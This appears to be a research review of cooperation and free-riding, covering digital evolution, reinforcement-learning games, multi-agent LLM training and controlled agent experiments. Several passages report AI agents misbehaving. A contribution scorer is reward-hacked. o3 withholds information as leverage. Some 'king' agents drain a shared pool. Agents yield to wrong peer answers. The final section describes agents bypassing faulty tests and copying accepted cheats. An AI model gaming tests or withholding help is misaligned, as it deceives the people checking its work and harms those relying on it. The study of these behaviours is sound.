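The evidence that cooperation resists invasion is weaker than the evidence that it emerges. To test invasion, Jha and colleagues switched off mutation and added working copiers and the stealing instruction, each at 1 per cent, to a population of random bytes. Thieves stayed below 20 per cent. This shows that thieves do not take over a new population, but a stricter test would add a few thieves to an established population of non-thieves.

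The programs' code also became more complex in some conditions. The researchers measured this with "higher-order entropy", which is high when individual bytes vary but the code still compresses well because longer sequences recur. Stealing was uncommon whether programs met random partners or only their four neighbours on a grid, but the code was 2.8 standard deviations more complex with local pairing. This comparison therefore doesn't directly link complexity to cooperation.

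More direct evidence comes from runs in which programs could also give energy away. Code was simpler in runs where stealing was widespread and more complex in runs where sharing was widespread, but those runs also differed in which program supplied the energy for each operation.

Local pairing mattered more when some places on the grid supplied more energy than others. Randomly paired populations then stayed simple and energy-poor, while locally paired ones evolved complex, cooperative programs.

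In a further experiment, programs earned energy by doing sums. Two programs that added their inputs together earned more in total than two that worked alone, but a program could earn the most by working alone while its partner did the joint sum. The populations nevertheless came to favour the joint sum. It became much rarer when programs had to develop their own way of sharing inputs, even though cooperating still earned a pair more energy.

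### Specialists that emerge through competition

In *Emergent Specialization in Learner Populations*, Li (2026) tested whether competition could make identical learners specialise. Eight learners used five forecasting methods to make predictions from real data, such as weather records, taxi trips and cryptocurrency prices. Conditions switched among four or six types, such as clear, cloudy, rainy and extreme weather. In each round, every learner chose a method based on its past success in those conditions, and only the best performer learned from the result. A learner that happened to win a few rainy rounds became better at them and won more.

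The populations ended up using 87 per cent of the available methods on average and predicted 26.5 per cent better than uniform populations, but in these runs learners also received a bonus for working in their preferred conditions. Competition alone still produced specialists, though much weaker ones. Li measures specialisation from 0, for a learner with no preference, to 1, for a learner with a single speciality. The average was 0.75 with the bonus, 0.33 without it and 0.13 for learners that chose at random. With four types of conditions, a score of 0.33 corresponds to a learner putting about 70 per cent of its preference on one type, and 0.75 to about 93 per cent.

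The uniform populations used the single best method in all conditions. A single learner that changed methods with the conditions might have matched the specialists, and Li acknowledges that the study lacks this comparison.

These results show that specialisation can emerge, but not that it is stable. Each run lasted 500 rounds, with the same eight learners and no change in how often each type of conditions occurred. Li argues mathematically that identical learners have a reason to move to less crowded conditions, which explains why they diverge. The argument does not show that the resulting specialists could resist a newcomer.

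Removing the rain specialist would test ecological stability. Another learner would probably replace it, since some learner has to win the rainy rounds. If the simulation also let successful learners multiply, adding a learner that switches methods would test whether a generalist could displace the specialists. Even if the specialisation proved stable, it would not be division of labour in the strict sense, because no learner uses another's output.

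### The Clean Up game

Agents do use each other's work in a game called Clean Up. *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (2018) used it to study reinforcement learning, in which agents learn from rewards. Players earn a point for each apple they collect. As pollution builds up in a nearby river, apples grow more slowly and eventually stop growing. Cleaning the river earns no points, and players have to leave the orchard to do it (*Social diversity and social preferences in mixed-motive reinforcement learning*, 2020). A clean river benefits every player, so a player that only picks apples is free-riding on those who clean.

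In the 2018 experiments, agents cleaned more, and collected more apples as a group, if their training penalised them for earning more than others. Penalising them for earning less did not help. In *Learning Reciprocity in Complex Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2019), some agents learned to imitate how much a selfish partner cleaned. The partner then cleaned far more than selfish agents normally did, because its cleaning encouraged the imitators to clean.

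Researchers have kept using the game, sometimes with different rewards. *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023) added a small private reward for cleaning. *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games* (2026) used the game to study how altruism and a fairness objective affect performance and equality.

Clean Up allows a division of labour between cleaners and pickers, but a full-time cleaner receives no reward under the original rules. Training agents on the group's total reward would remove that obstacle, although shared rewards can also produce idle members (see the next section). Because the number of players is fixed, free-riding spreads through learning rather than through free-riders reproducing faster than contributors.

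### How much depends on the rules

Equations usually start from a list of possible types, but Tierra produced types that Ray had not designed, including free-riders that exploited other free-riders. Simulations can also isolate causes that are hard to separate in laboratory cultures. Goldsby, for example, removed competition between groups but kept competition within them.

The rule for allocating processor time can change which types of program do well. In Tierra, giving every program turns of equal length favours short programs, and Ray studied ecology in detail only in communities where selection favoured short programs. When longer programs received proportionally more processor time, long runs produced communities dominated by programs of about 400 to 800 instructions. Parasites should gain little advantage from leaving out the copying routine under that rule, so their success in Tierra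 may be largely due to how Ray allocated time.

In Jha and colleagues' runs with sharing, changing which program was charged for an operation helped determine whether stealing or sharing became common. An operator of AI agents must similarly choose whether to charge a request to the agent that makes it or the agent that answers it.

The way a simulation represents decisions can also restrict what evolves. *Evolution of self-organized division of labor in a response threshold model* studied simulated insect workers that take up a task when the need for it passes their individual threshold. Specialists evolved when switching tasks took time, and also without that delay if selection strongly favoured an uneven split of workers between tasks. But the rules for how each need grew and shrank largely fixed how many workers did each task, so the numbers were hard to change even under strong selection.

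In *The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments*, Bejjani, Van Amburg and colleagues (2025) evolved populations of more than 60,000 agents controlled by small neural networks. The agents had no assigned goal and reproduced when they had gathered enough resources. Some behaviours, such as long trips to collect resources, emerged more reliably in larger worlds, and others appeared only when the world and population were large enough. A trial with a dozen AI agents could similarly miss behaviour that would appear among thousands.

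## Language models trained in pairs and teams: idle members and lost abilities

Training every member of a team on the team's result removes the incentive to free-ride that pickers have in Clean Up, because a member that hurts the team's result also lowers its own reward. But a shared reward does not show how much each member contributed. Working this out is called credit assignment, and when training assigns credit wrongly, a member can end up contributing almost nothing.

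### How silence earns credit

Developers often train a language model by having it attempt the same problem several times and scoring each attempt. Training then makes the text of above-average attempts more likely and the text of below-average attempts less likely. When the members of a team share a reward, training reinforces or discourages everything they wrote during an attempt equally.

Suppose a planner and a reasoner attempt a problem four times and succeed twice. A correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, so the average is 0.5. Training weights everything written in an attempt by that attempt's score minus the average, which is +0.5 for a success and −0.5 for a failure. If the reasoner sent a blank message in a successful attempt, training reinforces it as strongly as the planner's correct working.

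Blank messages also occur in failed attempts, where training discourages them. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2026) proved that subtracting the team's score without a member from the shared reward does not change the average direction of that member's training, provided that this score does not depend on what the member wrote. A shared reward therefore favours useful work on average, but only weakly. If a working reasoner raises the team's success rate from 60 to 65 per cent, the difference would reach twice its standard error only after about 750 attempts with a working reasoner and 750 with a silent one. With such a weak signal, a small bias elsewhere in the training could decide whether the reasoner keeps working.

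### A planner and an idle reasoner

In *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) think they have found such a bias. They studied ReMA, which Wan and colleagues published earlier that year. In ReMA, a planner (the "meta-thinking agent") guides the work on a maths problem and a reasoner carries it out, in alternating turns. The two share the same weights and differ only in their prompts. Training gives every turn the same credit, based on whether the final answer is right.

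In one problem, the agents had to count the ways to arrange the letters of ELLIPSE. The planner accounted for the two Ls but not the two Es, and calculated 7!/2!, or 2,520. The reasoner sent a blank message. The planner then declared the problem finished, and the reasoner repeated 2,520. After Zhang and colleagues changed the training, the planner instead asked which letters were repeated. The reasoner found both pairs and reached the correct answer, 1,260.

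To measure idleness, the researchers blocked the model from attending to any of the text of one step and measured how much its predictions for the next step changed. Little change meant that the step had little influence. This measures influence on the next step rather than quality, so a misleading step could score highly, and a step that mattered only much later would score low.

Both agents had substantial influence before training. During training, the reasoner's influence rose slightly and then fell towards zero, while the planner's grew. The researchers also tried new prompts, which told the planner to leave the calculations to the reasoner and told the reasoner never to send a trivial reply. The pairs scored as follows on MATH500, a test of 500 maths problems:

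| Pair | Percentage correct |
|---|---|
| Untrained | 75.0 |
| Trained with ReMA | 74.4 |
| Trained with ReMA, with prompts against idling | 75.6 |
| Trained with the repaired method (described below) | 78.4 |

The identity of the fourth pair is inferred from the main results, where the repaired method scores 78.6. The other three scores differ by at most six problems, which could easily be chance. The evidence that training made the reasoner idle is therefore stronger than the evidence that idling lowered the pair's score.

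### Dividing by the number of turns

Zhang and colleagues trace the idling partly to a detail of the training formula. To stop long exchanges from dominating, ReMA divides the push from each attempt by its number of turns. The push at a given turn is

g = Z/T

Here Z is what the push would be without the division, and T is the number of turns in the attempt. Now take a short and a long exchange that start from the same point and earn the same final reward. The sizes of their pushes compare as follows:

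|g_short| / |g_long| = (T_long / T_short) / κ

κ is the size of the long exchange's Z divided by the size of the short one's. The short exchange gets the larger push whenever κ is less than T_long/T_short.

Suppose the short exchange takes 2 turns and has a summed contribution Z of 1, while the long one takes 6 turns and has a Z of 2. The push is then 1/2 for the short exchange and 2/6 for the long one, which is two-thirds as large. The long exchange would need a Z of 3 to get the same push as the short one.

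Idling tends to shorten an exchange. In the first 20 training steps, attempts with blank or copied messages had fewer turns than other attempts. When these shorter attempts succeed, training reinforces them more strongly than longer attempts in which both agents worked.

When short attempts fail, however, the same division makes training discourage them more strongly. Zhang and colleagues write that training penalises short failures less, but their formula implies the opposite. The two effects could partly cancel, so the theorem alone does not show that training will drift towards idling.

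The researchers got better evidence that the division does harm by putting it back into their repaired method. The score on OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, fell from 52.3 to 47.9 per cent, and scores on three other tests also fell. Removing the division from ReMA reduced the idling but did not end it.

### Giving credit for contributions

The repaired method drops the division and makes two further changes. It gives each step extra credit based on its estimated influence on the next step, averaged over similar steps from other attempts so that the exact wording matters less. It also lets the reasoner discard its earlier messages and start again. The method credits a restart if ignoring those messages raises the model's confidence in a correct final answer or lowers its confidence in a wrong one. Each kind of credit counts a tenth as much as the final result.

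The average scores on seven maths tests were:

| Model size (parameters) | One agent, trained | Untrained pair | ReMA pair | Repaired pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 45.7 | 30.6 | 42.6 | 48.1 |
| 7 billion | 55.1 | 50.2 | 52.0 | 58.4 |
| 14 billion | 58.1 | 55.4 | 57.2 | 62.5 |

The ReMA pair did worse than a single trained agent at every model size, so dividing the work brought no advantage until the repair. The repair also made training more stable. With the 7-billion-parameter model, ReMA's reward dropped to zero after 150 steps, while the repaired method kept working. Better credit assignment may not explain the whole gain, because the researchers also trained the repaired model on examples of restarting generated with GPT-4o.

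They also tried having a separate model score every turn. Training collapsed after about 30 steps, and they attribute the collapse to reward hacking. An agent can learn to raise its contribution score without contributing more, much as a free-rider can evade policing.

Li and colleagues measure contribution by removing an agent. When a thinker and a solver work as a pair, the thinker's credit is the pair's score minus the solver's score alone, so the thinker gets no credit if the solver would have got the answer anyway. The solver needs a different rule, because removing it leaves no final answer.

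With one training algorithm, this method beat a shared reward in 13 of 18 comparisons across four models, including gains of 1.0 to 2.2 points on MATH500 for every model. With another algorithm and Olmo 3, it scored 84.4 on MATH500, compared with 87.0 for the shared reward. The method also needs extra runs, and the researchers did not give the shared reward equal compute.

Removing one agent at a time can miss contributions that overlap. If either of two testers would catch the same bug, removing one changes nothing, so neither gets credit, even though the bug would get through if both were removed. Yang, Mallick and colleagues (2025), in *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?*, propose using the Shapley value, which averages what a member adds over every order in which the team could assemble. The tester who joins first adds the full value and the other adds nothing. Each joins first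 in half the orders, so each gets half the credit.

An agent that does nothing gets no credit under this rule, and an agent that does harm can get negative credit. Yang and colleagues expect an agent that duplicates another's work to earn almost nothing, but in the example a duplicate earns half the credit, so an agent could still gain by copying a teammate. The calculation also takes a lot of computation, since a team of ten has 1,024 possible subsets, while removing one agent at a time takes only 11 runs. Yang and colleagues present only theory and leave the experiments to others.

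Credit can also go to individual messages. *The Trace Is the State* (2026) estimates what a message was worth by re-running the team from the point where an agent sent it. A simpler option is to add a reward for each agent's own task. *Stronger-MAS* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2025) rewards a coder when its code passes the tests, and a tester when a known correct solution passes the tester's tests. Both also receive the team's reward. This resembles a bacterium's tied private benefit, because an agent that stops working loses its own reward as well as a share of the team's.

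Some teams don't need such measures. In *Compositional RL*, Feng, Tsvetkov and colleagues (2026) trained one model alongside three larger models with fixed weights, and rewarded it only for the team's result. The team performed better with the trained model than with the untrained one in all 24 combinations of task and collaboration method, and better than with any of the alternatives in 21. *Avalon-M1* (2026) also cites a hide-and-seek game in which agents developed a division of labour from a shared team reward.

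Feng and colleagues explain that removal-based credit would have added nothing in their set-up, where a model is trained among fixed partners. The partners' expected score without the trained model is the same for every attempt at a given problem, so subtracting it lowers each attempt's score and the average score by the same amount and leaves the training signal unchanged. This makes Li and colleagues' gains harder to interpret, since some of the gains may come from how the credit was rescaled or from the separate rule for the solver.

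### Collapse onto one agent

Members can also become idle because a coordinating agent stops giving them work. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of 84 works, describes coordinators that send nearly every task to one agent that is only slightly better than the others, and coordinators that stop delegating altogether.

If agent A solves 62 per cent of tasks and agent B solves 60 per cent, a coordinator rewarded only for results does best by sending every task to A. If the agents also learn from the tasks they receive, only A improves and the gap widens. The reverse happens between two cross-feeding microbes, where each type does best when it is rare. Being idle does not make B more useful unless A is overloaded or B can do something that A cannot.

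Zhang's survey found no general remedy, although teams organised as debates partly avoid the problem by rewarding diversity. Limiting how many tasks each agent can take might help, because the coordinator would then need B whenever A reached its limit. This would also keep B practised as a backup, though results would be slightly worse while A is working well.

The developers of Kimi K2.5, a Chinese system that can run up to 100 sub-agents, used temporary bonuses to keep the coordinator delegating. Its reward is

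r = r_result + λ₁ · r_parallel + λ₂ · r_finish

The second term rewards the coordinator for speeding up work by splitting it. That alone would encourage the coordinator to start sub-agents that do nothing useful, so the third term rewards it when the sub-agents finish. Both bonus weights, λ₁ and λ₂, fall to zero during training, so the coordinator is eventually rewarded only for good results. According to the survey, a coordinator can go back to working alone as these bonuses disappear. That may be the right choice if the task never needed a team.

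### Is an idle member free-riding?

Both Li and colleagues and Zhang's survey call idling under a shared reward "free-riding". By the definition used here, ReMA's reasoner is not a free-rider, because it does no better than the planner: both get the same reward, and the reasoner cannot use the effort it saves for anything else. The two roles also share one set of weights, so their relatedness in Hamilton's rule is 1, and no idle variant can outcompete an active one. The idling is a fault in the training rather than a conflict of interest, so developers can fix it by improving the training signal, without a deterrent.

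Giving the two roles separate weights would not change this as long as they received equal rewards. Idling would become free-riding if each agent were also penalised for its own effort. Suppose a correct answer earns each of two agents 1 unit, and the reasoner's work raises the chance of success from 60 to 65 per cent but incurs a penalty of 0.08. Working then earns the reasoner an extra 0.05 on average, which is less than the penalty. The pair's combined reward before the penalty would rise by 0.10, so the work is worth doing, but the reasoner does better by idling. A developer who penalises each agent for the tokens it uses, in order to save money, could create this conflict by accident.

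An agent may also stop helping because it gained too little from helping its training partners. *MAPoRL* (2025) analyses a model trained beside a fixed partner that collaborates only some of the time. If the partner collaborates less often than a certain threshold, the trained model does best by working independently. Training both partners together can avoid this, but only if the benefit of collaborating is large enough. Agents may also reduce their effort merely because they have peers, as the next section describes.

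### Do agents lose abilities they delegate?

A model's weights do not change between training runs, whereas mutations can damage a microbe's gene while the microbe is not using it. A builder agent that leaves its testing to a teammate for a year can therefore still test as well as before if it has the same tools and information. It can become dependent on the teammate if developers retrain it and its weights change. It can also become dependent with the same weights, if someone removes its testing tools or if only the teammate has seen the records of past failures.

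Few studies test team-trained models on their own. Feng and colleagues did, and their model's average solo score rose from 48.4 per cent to between 52.3 and 54.7, depending on how the team had worked together. The solo score rose in 21 of the 24 combinations, stayed level in one and fell in two, both on KernelBench, a test of writing fast code for graphics processors. In one of those two, the solo score fell from 10.3 to 9.4 per cent while the team's score rose from 11.2 to 20.1.

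A model that had come to depend on its partners would score lower alone as the team's score rose, but a drop of 0.9 points is too small to be good evidence of dependence. The general improvement is not strong evidence against it either, because the model worked on whole problems with its partners and so never handed over a task that it might then have forgotten how to do. The researchers also tested it only on the kinds of task it had trained on.

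Zhao and colleagues gave their agents more distinct roles. In one experiment, a tool-using agent and a planning agent had to find a path across a ten-by-ten grid. Each started as a copy of a small model with 1.7 billion parameters and then trained separate weights. The researchers also swapped the trained agents' roles:

| Arrangement | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| One untrained agent | 5% |
| Untrained pair | 10% |
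| Two agents trained separately, then paired | 16% |
| Pair trained together | 96% |
| The same pair with their roles swapped | 6% |

The swap shows that the two agents had become specialists that could not replace each other. It is weak evidence that either had lost an ability. The untrained pair solved only 10 per cent of the problems, so any loss could be at most a few points. A stricter test would compare each trained agent, working alone, with the untrained model. Zhao and colleagues did not report this comparison.

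The specialists' dependence on each other was also avoidable, because a single model trained in both roles did almost as well as two separate models. Separate models were better by 1 to 3 points on three coding benchmarks, where writing code and writing tests are quite different jobs. On OlympiadBench, the single model scored 39.6 per cent and the separate models 35.2. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the maths roles overlap, so training in one can also improve the other. This fits the theory that specialisation helps less when tasks do not interfere with each other.

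Other teams depend much less on joint training. *Reducing Cognitive Overhead in Tool Use via Multi-Small-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) replaced both members of a jointly trained pair with untrained models, and performance fell by only 3.6 points.

How well a model performs alone is a poor guide to how much its team would lose without it. Feng and colleagues removed one model at a time from teams drawn from five groups of models, using 12 methods of collaboration and 12 sets of problems. In 12 of 15 comparisons, they found no significant relationship between a model's performance alone and the team's loss without it, and in the other three the relationship was weak. An operator who wants to know which agent matters most to the team therefore has to remove each one and measure the loss. Feng and colleagues did not test models that stay in the team but give wrong answers, which could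 do more damage than removing them. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2024 study of faulty agents, which found that teams with a boss and workers withstood failures better than flat teams or chains.

Training one ability can also weaken another even when no agent delegates work. *ParetoRSI-Gym* (2026) had AI agents choose training data over several rounds to improve small language models in medicine, coding and maths. Average scores rose by 4.3 points in medicine and 3.2 in coding, but fell in maths. In one run, a single round improved all three, but later rounds reversed some of the gains.

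None of these studies retrains an agent while a teammate does one of its tasks and then tests the agent alone on that task. To do so, researchers could retrain one copy of a builder alongside a tester and another copy only on building, with no tester. They would then give each copy, working alone, the testing problems it had solved before retraining. If both got worse by the same amount, narrow training would be the likely cause, and adding some testing to it might prevent the loss. If the copy with a tester got worse by more, relying on a teammate would have caused the additional loss.

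## Controlled experiments: language-model agents sharing resources and copying cheats

Agents can change how they treat one another without retraining, because their behaviour depends on their context as well as their weights. In the experiments in this section, researchers put several agents built on already trained models into a game or a shared task and varied the situation. The agents' weights stayed fixed and no agent multiplied, so these experiments can show when agents contribute, take or copy, but not whether contributors would multiply faster than free-riders.

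### Help that costs nothing

The helping experiments in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* ran for 20 rounds with ten agents, all using the same model. The agents held 100 pieces of information between them, and each always had two tasks that needed four pieces apiece. A public directory showed who held what. An agent that sent a piece kept its own copy, and the instructions told everyone to maximise the group's revenue. Agents programmed to ask for everything they lacked, send everything others asked for and submit at once completed 204 tasks on average. The table gives results for five of the eight models, all from 2025, as percentages of that maximum:

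| Model | Normal rules | Software makes the requests | Software answers the requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 17 | 15 | 95 |
| o3-mini | 50 | 17 | 92 |
| GPT-5-mini | 39 | 19 | 95 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65 | 91 | 80 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79 | 99 | 89 |

More capable models did not reliably do better. OpenAI's o3 did much worse than the smaller o3-mini, and the correlation between general ability and results was only 0.16. With eight models, though, even a fairly strong relationship could go unnoticed.

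The researchers attribute the low scores in the middle column to withholding, but o3-mini's agents answered 95 per cent of requests under the normal rules and did far worse when software made their requests for them. The large number of automatic requests may have confused the agents as well as testing their willingness to help.

The evidence of deliberate withholding is stronger for o3. In 39 per cent of its private notes, it wrote about holding information back or using it as leverage, and it called one piece "a great bargaining chip", although the game had no market. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 never wrote such notes.

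Paying the sender a tenth of a task's value for each piece nearly tripled o3's output, to about half the maximum. A list of explicit steps raised output by 83 per cent. The payment gives the sender a private benefit, as quorum sensing did for bacteria in a medium with adenosine.

### Taking from a shared stock

When agents draw on a shared stock, each one gains by taking more. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced GovSim, an early test of this situation. In one version, five agents fish a lake that holds up to 100 tons. Each month they choose their catches privately, then see what everyone took and discuss it. The remaining fish double, up to 100 tons, but the stock collapses if it falls below 5 tons.

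The group can therefore take half the fish each month without shrinking the stock. When the lake is full, that is 10 tons per agent. If each agent takes 15 tons, only 25 tons remain. These double to 50, and the safe catch falls to 5 tons per agent.

The best of the 15 models, GPT-4o, sustained the shared stock for 12 months in 53 per cent of runs, and many models never did. Agents overused the stock less when they could talk, and they also did better with a prompt asking them to consider what would happen if everyone took too much. But according to *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025), this prompt also states the safe limit, so the agents may have benefited from being told the limit rather than from the moral reasoning.

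One of these experiments resembles an invasion test. Four GPT-4o agents had three months to establish a sustainable routine before a fifth joined with instructions to maximise its own profit. Survival fell from 53 to 33 per cent, a difference of only three runs in 15. In one run the researchers describe, the original four persuaded the newcomer to take less. Unlike a microbial free-rider, the newcomer could be persuaded but could not multiply, so the test shows how much damage one greedy member does, not whether greed spreads.

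#### When one agent has more power

Borah (2026), in *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, changed who could take what. Four agents shared a pool of $120 that doubled after each round, up to the same limit. In the equal version, all four chose at once and could take up to $30 each. In the "boss" version, one agent chose last, after seeing what the others had taken. A "king" also chose last but could take everything that was left. Each agent's payoff per round was

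payoff = z/3 + R/4

where z is what the agent took and R is what remained after everyone had taken their share. Taking $3 more earns the agent 1 but lowers everyone's payoff by 0.75. The agent gains 0.25 and the group as a whole loses 2.

The table shows how many of five runs lasted all 12 rounds:

| Model | Equal power | Boss | King |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| GPT-5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
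| o3 | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| o4-mini | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Selfishness alone does not explain the kings' behaviour. Suppose the other three agents take $15 each from a full pool. A king that also takes $15 gets 20, while a king that takes the remaining $75 gets 25 and ends the game. Taking the $75 gains the king 5 but loses it as much as 220 over the next 11 rounds. A selfish king that planned ahead would wait until the last round to take everything left, as the kings did in the surviving GPT-4o and o3 runs that Borah describes. GPT-4o-mini's kings took 96 per cent of what was left and ended every game in the first round.

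A coordinating agent with unlimited access to an AI team's token budget is in the same position as the king. Capping how much it can draw might help, since GPT-5 always failed as a king with no cap but never as a boss with one.

#### When agents move in step

Agents can also overload a resource without any of them being greedy. Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, had seven agents decide, round after round, whether to try to use a resource with room for between one and six of them. They ran on very small language models (GPT-2, Pythia and OPT), which predicted the next round's demand from recent rounds. An agent tried to use the resource with probability

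p·m + (1 − p)(1 − m)

Here m is the model's estimate of the chance that demand will fit within capacity, and p is how closely the agent follows its model. If m is 0.8, an agent that fully follows its model (p = 1) tries 80 per cent of the time, and one that always goes against it (p = 0) tries 20 per cent of the time.

The more "sophisticated" populations in Johnson's study had a mixture of models, agents that adjusted p as they learned and, at the top level, agents that grouped with others like themselves. Despite the paper's title, the study did not compare stronger models with weaker ones. The simplest population caused the fewest overloads when capacity was below about half the number of agents, and the sophisticated populations did best when capacity was above that. The threshold stayed near half with 7, 11 and 15 agents.

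The effect reversed because the agents tended to split into two groups of about three, each acting together, plus one agent that acted alone. Three agents arriving together overload a resource with two places but fit into one with five.

The simplest population had a built-in advantage. Its agents used no language model, and each tried for a place with a probability equal to capacity divided by population, so average demand always matched capacity. By the binomial formula, seven such agents cause an overload in 32 per cent of rounds with two places and 36 per cent with five. Their relative success under scarcity is therefore evidence for acting independently at the right rate, not for using simpler AI. Counting overloads also ignores unused places. The grouped agents used only three or four places on average, even when more were free.

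Johnson cites a separate test by Mori and colleagues, in which larger commercial models did worse at the same game. An operator could avoid the problem by using a queue, so that the agents don't need to make predictions.

### Do reasoning models free-ride more?

In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) used a shared-good game to compare ordinary language models with reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering. Seven agents running on the same model played 15 rounds. Each agent received 20 tokens per round and could contribute any number of them to a pool, which the game multiplied by 1.6 and divided equally among the group.

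If all seven agents are in one group, a contributed token returns 1.6/7, or 0.23, to its contributor. An agent therefore ends up with more by keeping the token, although everyone would finish with 32 tokens if all contributed everything and with 20 if no one contributed. Before contributing, each agent chose between a group whose members could reward and punish one another and a group whose members could not.

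| Model | Type | Average contribution out of 20 | Contributions of 5 or less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | Ordinary | 18.7 | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Ordinary | 14.3 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | Ordinary | 13.7 | 0% |
| o3-mini, low effort | Reasoning | 9.3 | 7% |
| o3-mini, medium effort | Reasoning | 11.1 | 0% |
| o3-mini, high effort (one run) | Reasoning | 12.6 | 30% |
| o1-preview (one run) | Reasoning | 9.2 | 51% |
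| o1-mini | Reasoning | 5.4 | 69% |

The researchers call any agent that contributes 5 tokens or fewer a free-rider. This fits the definition used here only while others in the group are contributing. Once contributions fell to zero, as they eventually did with o1-mini, no agent did better than any other.

The comparison suggests that reasoning models cooperate less, but reasoning itself may not be the cause. In the three o3-mini rows, more reasoning was associated with higher average contributions, although very low contributions were also more common. The models also differ in many other ways, so something else in their training may explain the gap.

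Punishment did not sustain the successful groups. Every model rewarded more often than it punished, and GPT-4o's agents never punished, whereas people in a similar experiment punished more often than they rewarded. A reward took one token from the giver and added one to the receiver, so a free-rider risked little more than missing out on rewards.

*Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, a 2025 study of three models over ten rounds, found that cooperation began at roughly 40 to 60 per cent and then fell, more quickly when the prompts were in Vietnamese. Translating a prompt does not change what a free-rider gains, so payoffs alone cannot explain the decline.

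Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, tested 12 open-weight models, including 11 on how much they contributed to a shared good. Eight of the 11 contributed about as much as people do in the first round, but none matched people's contributions by the end. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, reversing the order in which the two actions were listed lowered one model's cooperation by 58 percentage points. A result from one prompt may therefore be a poor guide to how the same model would behave if the task were worded differently.

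A bargaining experiment in the same study suggests why reasoning might matter. When rejecting an offer earned an agent a fixed 40 points, it should have rejected anything lower. Only one model, the only one trained to reason, set its threshold at 40. Perhaps reasoning models respond to the payoffs they are given, while other models repeat familiar human behaviour. One model is weak evidence, and this explanation would not account for why o3 withheld information when doing so earned it nothing.

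### Roles without an operator, and effort beside peers

In *Emergent Relational Order in LLM Agent Societies*, Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026) simulated a village to see whether agents would settle into roles that nobody assigned. Most runs used DeepSeek-V3. Twelve of the 18 agents belonged to two families of six, and the other six had no relatives. In each of 30 rounds, the agents formed communities and discussed who should do what. Each agent then divided its labour among three goods, all of which it needed.

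The researchers scored how fixed the division of labour had become. The score levelled off at 0.972 when agents had balanced skills, but rose faster and reached 0.985 when different groups were good at different things. So roles settled even without differences in skill, much as they do among genetically identical yeast cells.

This is evidence that roles persist, but the village excluded most of what might disrupt them. Every agent had to put all its labour into something, so none could be idle. Each community shared out its goods by preference rather than contribution, which would have rewarded idleness had the rules allowed it. No agents died or joined. Roles also settled when the researchers removed parts of the emotional and ethical reasoning they had built into the agents. Roles may have persisted simply because the models repeated their earlier choices. Removing every agent that made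 a particular good would show whether others could take over its production.

Shehata and Li (2026), in *The Bystander Effect in Multi-Agent Reasoning*, looked for social loafing, the tendency of people to try less hard in larger groups. They ran 22,500 trials with three models on problems from three benchmarks. Each model worked alone, but its prompt described up to five other AI systems that had agreed on a wrong answer.

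With two such peers, GPT-5.4's accuracy fell from 100 to 43 per cent on one benchmark, from 100 to 23 on another and from 98 to 9 on the third. Gemini 3.1 Pro also did worse, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 never yielded to the peers. Swapping the order of two peers in the prompt could raise accuracy from 37 to 61 per cent.

Much of this was conformity rather than reduced effort. In the condition where accuracy fell to 23 per cent, the model's reasoning was valid in 68 per cent of trials, so in at least 45 per cent it reasoned validly but still gave a wrong answer. An experiment could isolate loafing by telling the model that peers were working on the problem but not showing it their answers.

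Shehata and Li propose that accuracy decays exponentially as social pressure builds up. Measured accuracy fell from 98 to 9 per cent with two peers, and was 8 per cent with five. If every peer added equal pressure, their formula would predict about 0.3 per cent with five. It can fit the measured result by giving later peers less weight, but then it predicts little about larger groups.

### How an accepted cheat spreads

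Besides misleading an agent with wrong answers, peers can show it how to pass tests by cheating. Vaid (2026) studied this in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, which reports 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents, about four-fifths of them running on OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna. Each agent received a programming problem in which one test expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed. The instructions forbade agents to bypass the tests or write code for particular test inputs, and told them to stop and explain if they could not finish.

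Only 7 per cent of agents cheated when they worked alone. In teams of 4 and 16, 33 per cent cheated in the first round, before they could see any teammate's work. The difference came from a sentence in the team instructions, not from being in a team. The sentence explained that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. When Vaid gave it to lone agents, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who saw an empty record without the sentence.

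The shared record listed each teammate's code from the previous round and labelled it accepted or rejected. Among agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94 per cent cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work. One example was enough for most models:

| Model | Cheated with no accepted cheat in view | Cheated with one in view |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% |
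| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% |

Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

#### Why rejecting a cheat gave little protection

The label on a cheat affected how many agents copied it. Copying fell from 96 to 68 per cent when agents saw a line stating that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance and penalised the cheater. But most agents still copied a cheat that the automatic system had labelled rejected. In another experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and rejected 171 of 172 cheats, and 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat also cheated.

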